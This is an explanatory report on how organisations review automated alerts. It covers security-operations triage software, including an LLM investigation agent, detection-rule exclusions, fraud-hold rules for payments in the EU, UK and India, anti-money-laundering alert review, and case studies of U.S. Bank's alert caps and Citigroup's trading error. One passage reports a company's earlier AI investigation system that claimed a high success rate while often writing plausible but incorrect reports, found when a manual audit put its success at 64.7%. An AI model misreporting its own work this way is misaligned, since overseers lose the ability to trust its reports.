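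An attack can end before a slow review begins. Li and colleagues examined 596 alerts at the internet company and found that most of the attacks behind them ended within four hours, although a few lasted more than a day. Some of the researchers work at a security laboratory of Tencent, and the team built an automated investigator that is easier to justify if attacks are short. If most attacks elsewhere are also this short, finding an attack on the day it starts, as the NCSA did for 66% of its attacks, is often too late to interrupt it.

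Successful attacks also take up staff time long after someone has stopped them. In the 28 NCSA cases with usable dates, the investigation afterwards lasted 53 days on average and 253 days at most. About two thirds of attacks needed at least two analysts. A manager who bases staffing on alert counts alone will leave this work out.

### Automatic closing at Sophos

Sophos monitors networks for many customers and uses software called AACT to close some of their alerts before Sophos analysts see them. AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, based mainly on what analysts did over the past day, week and month with similar alerts, such as those of the same type or about the same user. If the predicted probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert, usually within about three seconds of receiving it.

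Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. In a smaller set of 1.2 million alerts, analysts received 474,034 and opened investigations for 34% of those. Without AACT, they would have received all 1.2 million, and only about 13% would have been worth investigating. Experiments on rare targets suggest that raising this share might also help analysts notice real attacks, though Turcotte and colleagues didn't test this.

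To count mistakes, Sophos sends its analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close, a kind of random audit that also gives the software new decisions to learn from. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%. That term normally means the share of bad alerts that the software missed, but a sample of would-be-closed alerts directly measures the share of closed alerts that were bad. If the rate is the share of bad alerts missed, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts in six months, assuming that 13% of all alerts deserved an investigation. If it is the share of closed alerts that were bad, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000. Both estimates are compatible with the company's statement that each customer had less than one such alert a week.

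Sophos gives each type of alert equal weight in the sample, however common it is. Unless the company corrected for this, rare types influence the 1.36% estimate more than they should. Sophos also treats analysts' decisions as correct, so the estimate doesn't count attacks that both AACT and the analyst would dismiss.

Turcotte and colleagues found that in all but two of the missed cases, another alert from the same attack reached a person. In both exceptions, AACT had learned from wrong decisions by analysts. There may have been more such exceptions, because most closed alerts were not in the sample and an attack might have produced no other sign.

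AACT handles only alerts that have already passed several filters. In Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, the company describes two weeks of data from a system with a similar model at the end:

| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Events recorded | 11.8 trillion |
| Alerts from detection software | 2.6 billion |
| After grouping related alerts | 251.4 million |
| After removing known false or authorised activity | 211 million |
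| High and critical severity only | 138,917 |
| After the model closed unlikely threats | 81,573 |

The severity filter set aside 99.93% of alerts before they reached the model, which closed 41% of those it received. Analysts use the less severe alerts as background when they investigate a serious one. An attack that caused only medium-severity alerts might therefore get no review, and the model's error rate wouldn't include it. This gap is significant because Uetz and colleagues found that severity ranked alerts poorly on several recorded attacks.

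### An AI agent in daily use

Li and colleagues built SherAgent, which uses a language model to trace an alert back to the start of the attack. When an alert reports that a program contacted a malicious address, for example, the agent searches the logs to find what started the program, where its files came from and who downloaded them. Each investigation takes less than four minutes and costs about 10 cents.

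The internet company's SOC ran the agent on 53,849 alerts over several months. Staff checked ten investigations a day, 980 in all, and judged more than 96% successful. If the checkers were right, the true rate is probably within one or two percentage points of that. But the checkers saw the agent's finished report, so automation bias may have made them too generous.

The 96% success rate measures how often the agent found where an attack came from, not how many attacks it would dismiss as harmless. In tests on recorded alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found that language-model agents organised in common ways missed many attacks. Li and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their agent did a different task.

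The company's previous AI system shows why such checks are worthwhile. It reported a high success rate for its investigations, but a manual audit in January 2026 found that only 64.7% had succeeded. The system had often written plausible but incorrect reports. If each check took as long as an ordinary review, ten a day would take one analyst two or three hours, which is little time to spend on catching an error of that size.

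Research rarely reports results from working SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a few tested a system in production. Even so, in SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey with 444 responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

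### How workload narrows detection

A SOC with too many alerts can also change the rules that produce them, usually by adding an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising alerts in a particular circumstance. For example, one public rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Microsoft's antivirus software does this during upgrades, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by the computer's own account. Deletions by other accounts still raise an alert.

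Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such changes through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security teams use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth doesn't just reflect a larger collection.

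Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, allowing for those too recent to follow that long. When maintainers did remove one, they usually did so within a year. A likely reason most exclusions last is that people review a rule when it fires too often, and an exclusion stops it from firing, which resembles the selective labels problem.

Maintainers don't seem to take more care with important rules. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection for a particular attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in place. The share was 86% where other rules covered the same technique. The first group may be too small to show a modest difference.

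A lasting exclusion can be correct, for example if the antivirus software still deletes its tasks during upgrades. The study counts how often rules became narrower, but has no data on attacks that went unnoticed as a result. When one of the researchers checked the study's automatic method, 83% of the additions it had identified were genuine, and it had missed some others.

SigmaHQ's maintainers also respond to reports from many organisations, so a single SOC's rules may develop differently. Teams that copy the collection inherit its exclusions, including some for software they don't use. Outside SigmaHQ, the only evidence comes from surveys. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, two in five respondents said they had disabled a detection rule, or considered doing so, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

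A SOC can widen its detection rules again after it learns of a missed attack. At the NCSA, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without triggering a network alert. The SOC then wrote a rule to detect this, which later caught an insider doing the same. But someone has to discover a missed attack before the rules can be changed, whereas analysts see unwanted alerts every day.

### How many alerts go uninvestigated?

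Surveys differ widely on the share of alerts that organisations investigate. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America about 2026 and found that organisations investigated 37% of alerts, CIO Dive reports. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) gives a similar result. Prophet Security's survey from the year before, reported in Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*, found that 28% went uninvestigated, which leaves 72% investigated.

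| Survey | Respondents | Alerts per day | Left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 (average) | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 (average) | 63% ("unaddressed") |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | about 100 (median) | 28% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | about 500 to 3,000, by company size | about 40% |

Sampling may explain much of the gap. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of about 100 alerts a day among Prophet's respondents. A few very large organisations can raise an average far above the median. If nine organisations each received 100 alerts a day and investigated 80% of them, while a tenth received 40,000 and investigated 30%, the median would be 100 alerts and the average 4,090, close to the figures in the two surveys. The typical organisation would investigate 80% of its alerts, but only 31% of all alerts would be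 investigated. Both surveys could therefore be accurate for the different organisations they sampled.

The surveys also differ in what they count. One organisation may count every raw alert and another only what remains after software has grouped related ones. The term "investigated" is also vague. According to TechSpective, the average organisation in the Ponemon survey had seven people to manage its alerts. To investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts, each person would have to handle about 229 a day, or one every 94 seconds in a six-hour day. That leaves time for little more than a glance, unless software did part of the work or people dealt with alerts in groups.

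Prophet's figures have the opposite problem. An organisation that investigated 72 of its 100 daily alerts for 75 minutes each would need 15 analysts working six hours a day. Most respondents probably had a fuller investigation in mind when they answered the question about time than when they answered the one about coverage.

The sponsors of all three surveys benefit if customers believe that people can't keep up with alerts. Crogl, which paid for the Ponemon survey, and Prophet sell AI for security operations, and Vectra AI sells detection software. This shared interest may have raised all the figures, through the choice of questions or respondents, but it doesn't explain why one survey found more than twice as many uninvestigated alerts as another.

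The fall in Prophet's figure from about 40% to 28% in a year is weak evidence of progress, because the 2026 respondents may have come from smaller organisations, though AI may also have helped. Expert Insights also reports that, in 2026, 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. That figure is the share of respondents who could recall at least one such case, so it doesn't measure the risk of leaving a typical alert uninvestigated.

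### Intezer's one per cent

The Hacker News reports a claim that reviewing alerts by severity misses about one real threat a week. The claim comes from Intezer, which used its own AI system to investigate 25 million alerts from working organisations. Nearly 1% of the confirmed incidents began with a low-severity or informational alert. The article says that an average organisation has about 450,000 alerts a year, and that 1% of this is roughly 54 threats.

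The 1% is a share of incidents, not of the 450,000 alerts, so the figure of 54 seems to be based on about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year in an average organisation, a number the article doesn't give. As a share of all alerts, 54 is 0.012%, or about one in 8,300.

The same result means that about 99% of confirmed incidents began with an alert above low severity, so on Intezer's figures a SOC that reviewed all such alerts would miss few incidents. One that reviewed only high and critical alerts could miss more, but the article gives no figure for medium ones. Finding the 54 threats behind low-severity alerts could be expensive. If 400,000 of the 450,000 alerts were low severity, people would have to review about 7,400 for each threat found. At €10 per review, that is €74,000 per threat, which would be worth paying only if a missed threat cost more than that on average.

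Intezer's software investigates every alert and passes less than 2% to people. Intezer claims that 98% of the software's verdicts are accurate, but this figure is of little use without the share of real threats the software missed. If 5,400 of 450,000 alerts led to incidents, software that dismissed every alert would be right 98.8% of the time.

Another of Intezer's results is more useful because it comes from checking decisions other software had already made. The company scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections. In 51% of these, the computer's security software had already marked the threat as dealt with. Intezer doesn't explain in the article how it chose which alerts to scan, so the infection rate may not apply to alerts in general.

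## Records from payments and money-laundering monitoring

A bank may use similar software to detect fraud and money laundering, but the limits on human review differ. A fraud check has to finish before the money leaves, so latency is the main limit. Money-laundering monitoring mostly covers payments that have already gone through, and an analyst can take days or weeks to review a case. The main limit there is the number of alerts, which can reach millions a year at large banks.

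The law largely determines how much time is available for fraud checks. The EU allows ten seconds for an instant payment, while the UK lets banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. In April 2026, India's central bank proposed a one-hour delay, but it had dropped the proposal by November.

### Ten seconds in the EU

Since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks that offer ordinary euro transfers must also let customers send instant ones at any time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the money to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. The review assumed for the example payment company takes 10 minutes, so software has to decide alone whether an instant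 payment goes ahead.

The time limit had already caused problems with sanctions checks. Many banks compared the payer and payee of every transfer with the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets it has frozen. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which involved nobody on the lists. Employees had time to check and clear flagged ordinary transfers but not instant ones, so banks rejected the instant ones. The lawmakers gave this account when explaining why they changed the rule, but they did not say how many payments were rejected.

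Under the new rule, a bank that offers instant transfers must screen its own customers against sanctions lists at least once a day, and again as soon as the lists change. It may not repeat the check during an instant payment. The work therefore depends on the number of customers and list changes, not on the number of payments. If a customer shares a name with a sanctioned person, an employee can check once whether they are the same person, without the ten-second limit that applies to instant payments. But each bank in a transfer now relies on the other to have screened its own customer properly. EU countries must set maximum fines of at least 10% of annual turnover for banks that fail to do so.

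Daily screening works for sanctions because a person's status rarely changes within a day. It can't replace fraud checks, since a fraudster may trick an honest customer at any moment. The ban on screening each payment covers only the EU's own asset freezes, so banks can still act on an instant payment under money-laundering law.

The European Union moved one fraud check to before the ten seconds begin. Before a customer authorises a transfer, her bank must compare the name she entered with the name on the receiving account and warn her if they differ. The bank can't use this check to stop her. She can also set a limit on her instant payments, and the bank must refuse any payment above it. Both measures make the customer the reviewer and take no analyst's time, but the warning may do little if a fraudster has already given her an explanation for it.

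Each year, banks must report the share of payments they rejected because of sanctions. The European Commission has until 9 October 2028 to evaluate whether daily screening prevents unnecessary obstacles to instant payments.

### Four business days in the UK

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have had more time to investigate suspicious payments. They can delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the two deadlines. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. If an order arrives on a Thursday, the deadlines are the end of Friday and the end of the following Wednesday.

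Because of the earlier deadline, a bank with a long queue can lose its right to the longer hold. In the queueing example, alerts at the overloaded payment company waited 2.3 days after a month. With that backlog, analysts would open most alerts too late to use that right, however many days the law allows for the rest of the investigation.

Reasonable grounds require more than speculation but less than knowledge of a fraud. A bank can take its software's assessment into account, but the FCA warns that a payment isn't suspicious merely because it is unusual for that customer. An unusual payment justifies only further enquiry. A bank therefore can't hold every payment above a low risk threshold for four days and decide later which ones it had reasonable grounds to hold.

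The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied, and it normally has to tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day. The power doesn't cover card payments that the recipient initiates or cases where the bank suspects the payer.

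Some firms wanted to use the time to talk customers out of a payment. They told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA confirmed that the rules allow firms to use the time this way. This kind of review differs from those in the staffing examples because the analyst may already be sure that the payment is a scam but still need several conversations to convince the customer.

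### Fewer scams, but no test of the delays

*Independent evaluation of APP scam policies*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), assesses UK policy on authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the evaluation, which mainly concerns a rule that took effect on 7 October 2024. The rule requires banks to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. According to a presentation by Frontier Economics, the evaluation does not cover the law on delayed payments.

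In the first year of the reimbursement rule, the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than the 2023 average, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks and other payment firms spent an extra £44 to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration. The net benefit was therefore £17 to £29 million. Frontier Economics also made a wider estimate that added £18 million for the expected fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million for a rise in international scams, which the rule doesn't cover. On those assumptions, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

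The evaluation can't show how much of the fall in fraud was due to reimbursement, because the rule applied to all firms at once and left no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that had started with the highest rates. The evaluators read this as a sign that the new incentive worked, but unusually high rates often fall back anyway. Firms also gained the power to delay payments only three weeks after the reimbursement rule began, which may have contributed to the fall.

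The trade association UK Finance found the opposite trend. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* puts UK Finance's figure for 2025 at £576.4 million, up 19% in a year. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams can take years to discover, so the claims closed in 2025 include many older scams, while Frontier's evaluation is missing recent ones that victims haven't yet noticed. The two datasets agree when investment scams are excluded and both use the same dating method. The evidence for a fall is therefore stronger for scams that victims discover quickly.

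Neither source gives a count of the genuine payments delayed by the stronger controls. Frontier Economics found that payments had become more difficult in some cases and saw limited evidence of serious wider harm, but lacked the data to put a value on it. If these difficulties cost customers £20 million a year, they would offset most or all of the £17 to £29 million benefit. The FCA has asked banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment eventually went through. Those records could be used to count how many held payments were genuine if banks also find out which released and refused payments were scams.

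### India's one-hour delay

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed a delay that would need hardly any analysts in *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). Transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly €100) or more would be held for an hour, during which the payer could cancel. If a payment looked unusual, the payer's bank would ask the payer to reconfirm it, and would carry it out if the payer did so. Merchant payments and recurring payments would be exempt.

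The RBI's ₹10,000 threshold would have selected payments for delay by their amount instead of by a risk score. Payments above it made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. The RBI didn't say how many honest transfers would have been delayed. If one in 10,000 transfers above the threshold were fraudulent, 9,999 customers would wait an hour for each victim who had a chance to reconsider. Customers could exempt a particular payment or recipient, which would reduce these delays, but the RBI recognised that fraudsters could persuade victims to do the same.

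An hour's pause may also be too short for some scams. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. A pause could relieve the pressure on someone who has just had a frightening phone call, but it seems less likely to help a victim who has trusted the fraudster for a month. According to UK Finance, victims of romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realise what has happened.

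The delay would have cost money even without reviewers. UPI, India's instant-payment network, carries more than 85% of the country's digital payments by number. Kawale (2026), in *RBI's lagged credit proposal may raise costs, need switch changes*, quotes an industry source who expected extra load on the central system that routes UPI payments. Banks would have had to pay for the changes.

Panda's *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (2026) reports that the RBI's draft rules of November 2026 leave out the one-hour delay. Customers could instead choose a trusted person to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If that person didn't respond within an hour, the bank would reject the transfer. Someone outside the scam would then review the transfer, but only for customers who sign up, and the option doesn't cover UPI payments. The Free Press Journal's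 *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start date.

The rules differ in their defaults as well as their time limits:

| Rule | Payments that wait | Longest wait | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, instant payments | None | 10 seconds | The payer gets the money back |
| UK, power to delay | Those with reasonable grounds for suspicion | End of the fourth business day | The bank must pay or have grounds to refuse |
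| India, April proposal | Most personal transfers of ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | The payment goes through |
| India, November draft | Those above the customer's own limit, if she has signed up | 1 hour | The bank rejects the payment |

Singapore decides what to delay based on recent events. According to the RBI, banks there must impose restrictions for at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device. These restrictions affect few payments by customers who keep the same phone and pay the same people. They also miss scams in which victims use their usual phone to pay an account they have paid before.

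### Who pays for a wrong hold

A UK bank that delays a legitimate payment owes the customer any resulting interest and charges, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses. The FCA's example of a wider loss is an investment opportunity missed because the money arrived late. Firms that start payments on customers' behalf said that a delay may also lead a shop to assume the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, even though the payment arrives days later.

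This division of costs gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. Suppose a £10,000 transfer might be a scam, and the sending bank would have to pay £5,000 of the reimbursement. If a review costs £10 and always reveals the scam, holding the transfer saves the bank money on average when the probability of a scam is above 0.2%. At that probability, the bank would delay 499 honest payments to stop one scam, and the customers making those payments would bear most of the harm from the delay. The requirement for reasonable grounds protects them better than the bank's financial interest does.

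Holds on the receiving side can last longer. In September 2026, the RBI proposed that banks immediately hold amounts linked to fraud in suspected mule accounts, as Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports. The account holder would have 20 days to explain the transactions. A shopkeeper who unknowingly sold goods to a fraudster may need the money to pay suppliers, so a quick review matters more to her than how long she has to respond.

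India's Supreme Court recently urged banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour, and to compensate victims when poor checks contribute to a loss. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) supports this, citing more than 21,900 complaints in eight months about "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police officers and frighten victims into paying. The complaints involved over ₹6.47 billion, or almost ₹300,000 each on average. Losses of that size justify many reviews, but past behaviour is a weak guide to large payments, since few people buy a home or pay for surgery often enough to have a pattern.

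### From an alert to a SAR

Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $9,500 in cash on four days in one week. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to avoid the report. A monitoring rule for this pattern raises an alert, usually after the deposits have gone through. An analyst reviews the account history and closes the alert if it shows that the customer is depositing takings from a restaurant he owns. Otherwise an investigator examines the customer's other accounts and the people he deals with.

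If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank generally has 30 days from detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The SAR includes a written account of what happened, which police and other agencies can search for. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't correct a mistake in it.

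A fraud alert and a money-laundering alert about the same payment may need separate reviews. In the UK, the FCA treats a bank's decision to delay a payment as distinct from its decision to report a suspicion to the authorities. Evidence that justifies a delay doesn't automatically require a report.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, published the best-known figures on this work in 2018. The 19 banks it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs. The banks had an interest in showing that the system was burdensome, and the figures are now old. Total filings have grown since then, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs from all types of financial institution in the 2023 fiscal year.

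The survey also gives a rough upper limit on the average time per alert. The banks employed about 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, the average would be 1.4 hours per alert. The true average must be lower, because many of these employees checked new customers or did other work. It also combines alerts that an analyst closes in minutes with cases that take an investigator days.

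### Why a low yield doesn't prove waste

The share of alerts that become SARs is an imperfect measure of precision, which is the share that involved crime, because a SAR records only that the bank was suspicious. A bank can raise its SAR share by reporting doubtful cases to protect itself from criticism. If one bank files 40 SARs from 1,000 alerts and another files 200 from 1,000 similar alerts, the second bank may have better software or may be more worried about criticism.

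A low share can also be worth the cost. At €10 per alert, a report that takes 25 alerts to produce costs €250, which is worth paying if it helps to expose a trafficking ring but not if nobody ever uses it.

The 4% follow-up rate has a similar weakness, because police can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, for example when they search the database for a suspect's name years later. The share of investigations that benefit from bank reports is therefore a useful second measure. The US tax authority's criminal investigators have said that more than four in five of the investigations they recommended for prosecution involved a suspect with a related bank filing. But that figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs, and a related filing may have added nothing to the case.

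Neither measure shows what the monitoring rules missed. A bank could learn more by randomly auditing accounts without alerts, but an auditor may not recognise laundering. A bank that halves its alerts and still files the same number of suspicious activity reports can't be sure it has lost nothing, because a more careful review of the discarded alerts might have led to more reports.

### Software that sorts the alerts

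Banks have reported large gains from replacing fixed monitoring rules with machine learning. HSBC has said a system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old rules, with 60% fewer false positives. If 4% of the old alerts had been worth reporting, these gains would raise that share to between 17% and 29%. HSBC and Google both benefit from a good result, however, and the comparison leaves out any suspicious activity that neither system flagged.

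Project Hertha, an experiment that the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements completed in 2025, found a smaller benefit from a different kind of data. Its software analysed payments across many banks at once. Banks that used the software's results as well as their own found 12% more of the accounts involved in crime. The payments were artificial, so the researchers knew which accounts were involved in crime and could measure how many were missed, which HSBC could not. The artificial criminals may have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

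Surveys show how widely finance departments use AI agents but not whether the agents reduce this workload. An IDC survey reported by the Cyprus Mail found that 24% of organisations regularly use agents in finance. Where companies keep human checks, IDC recommends grouping related alerts into one incident and showing the software's output beside the original documents. Both could shorten a money-laundering review, since much of the work is gathering records from different systems, but IDC presents no measured results for either.

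### What oversight costs

In The Business Times, Wei You Pan cites a McKinsey figure that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of an AI customer-service agent. Fees for running the language model made up another 20 to 25%. The figures don't come from fraud or money-laundering review, and Pan notes that the shares will differ between tasks.

In that example, making the model free would cut running costs by a quarter at most, while halving the human checks would cut them by more than a third. This explains why companies want to reduce oversight, but oversight can still be inexpensive in absolute terms. If an agent handles a request for 40 cents and 30 of those cents pay for human checks, the checks make up 75% of the cost, yet the whole process may be far cheaper than having an employee answer every request. The 75% also leaves out what the checks save by preventing mistakes.

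Pan argues that banks should measure where a human check catches serious problems, changes a decision or only adds delay. Money-laundering teams could do this by recording how often an investigator reverses the software's recommendation. A low rate of reversals could mean that the software is reliable or that investigators defer to it too readily (automation bias). Planting test cases with known answers would help tell these apart.

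### What supervisors expect of alert review

US authorities have begun to relax some paperwork requirements. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators stated that a bank doesn't have to document its decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Nor does it have to conduct a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, if its normal monitoring would detect this. A bank must still monitor and report, and it can't limit its alerts to the number its staff can handle, as the case of U.S. Bank shows.

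The change should save analysts some time, but it has a drawback for banks that want to automate. Software that learns to close alerts needs examples of alerts that people closed, preferably with reasons. Auditors need the same records to check whether those decisions were right. A bank that stops recording reasons saves a few minutes per alert but loses some of the evidence it would need to show that software can safely take over.

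The EU is tying human review more closely to a decision's effect on the customer. From 10 July 2027, its new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow banks to use automated processes, including AI, but will require meaningful human intervention in decisions such as refusing or ending a customer relationship, where a mistake could leave an innocent customer without an account. Software could still close routine alerts on its own, where a mistake would let a possible crime go unreported.

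## Case reports from banks and trading firms

When a failure is large enough, a regulator or court may reconstruct it and publish the details. These records can include internal memos, the wording on an employee's screen and the minute a message arrived, details that surveys and companies' own figures rarely contain. Of the four cases below, one concerns money-laundering alerts, two concern share trading, and the last concerns a theft from a central bank's account.

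### U.S. Bank's alert caps

In 2012, U.S. Bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators for money-laundering alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank kept the number of alerts low enough for these investigators to handle. Its monitoring software checked customers' transactions against 22 rules. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, and it capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. One employee noted that the number of alerts reviewed depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this a risk.

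A cut-off set by staffing can leave out cases worth reviewing, and U.S. Bank had unusually good evidence that its cut-off did. Since 2007, it had tested its alert thresholds by reviewing transactions that fell below them. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of half the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). At the large US banks surveyed for 2017, only about one alert in 25 led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept showing that the thresholds missed suspicious activity.

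Managers had known about the staff shortage for years. In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" and forecast a 47% rise in alerts. The anti-money-laundering officer also pointed out that a regulator could use the test results to argue for more reviews. In April 2010, the same officer asked again to discuss hiring, but the chief compliance officer limited monitoring to what the existing team could handle. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warned against this several times. In 2013, employees listed the caps as a weakness in a draft presentation for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer removed them.

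The length of the queue did not show the problem, because the suppressed alerts were never added to it. The team could have kept up with its work every month while the bank missed hundreds of reports.

Another rule blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious the later activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. The rule discarded the later alerts instead of grouping them with the first. A 2013 review of three queries found that it had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Investigators also didn't review all the alerts that the software did raise. A check of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

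The bank later reviewed capped alerts from several periods between July 2012 and June 2014, which led to 987 late SARs. A separate review of the queries led to another 541. Together, the 1,528 reports covered more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN attributes all of them to suppressed alerts, but it gives the period of the second review as 2015 and 2016, after the caps had ended, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The reviews covered only part of the time that the caps were in force, so a complete review would probably have led to many more reports.

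Suspicious cases seem to have become rarer further below the limits. The bank's look-backs, including some on other failings, produced more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late SARs, or about one for every 11 alerts. The earlier tests had a much higher yield, probably because they sampled only the cases nearest the limit. Applying their 50% rate to all the suppressed alerts would therefore overstate how many suspicious cases were missed. In about 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 28% to 50%.

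Reviewing these alerts on time would have cost little compared with the penalties. Based on the 2017 survey, an alert takes at most 1.4 hours to review on average. At that rate, 24,000 alerts would occupy 21 people for a year. If each person cost the bank $150,000, the total would be about $3 million, and covering the whole period of the caps might have cost several times that. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case, though the two amounts partly overlap. The penalties were also for other failings, such as leaving non-customers' cash transfers out of the monitoring.

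### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Caps at U.S. Bank suppressed some alerts, so investigators never saw them. A Citigroup trader in London received the important warnings but clicked past them.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order screen had one field for the value of a trade and another for the number of units of a share index. At 08:54, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. A unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks.

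The trader checked the size, but only in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block concerned the order's total value and might have revealed the mistake, but because price data was missing, it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them.

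The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders, worth $248 billion, because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A second pop-up then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and asked the trader to confirm them. The trader clicked OK. This pop-up was short and showed the orders' actual value, so the length of the first list can't fully explain why the trader missed the error. The trader may have treated both pop-ups as a routine step, much as people in the experiments missed targets that rarely appeared.

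The trading software blocked another seven orders and, at 08:56:40, began selling the rest in small pieces. Over the next 14 minutes, it suspended 242 orders, some because a share price had moved too far. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 09:10:30, when the trader cancelled the order. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

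| Control | Could the trader override it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings | Yes | None |
| Hard limits on single orders | No | Cancelled $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Yes | None |
| Rejection by the trading software | No | Refused $7 billion |
| Suspension during trading | No | Suspended $163 billion |

The controls that the trader couldn't override stopped or suspended 94% of the order's value.

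Two teams were responsible for spotting such an order while it was trading. The first was away on planned leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but it didn't escalate them. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions and tried to find out the cause by phoning other desks and reading newswires. They didn't at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order.

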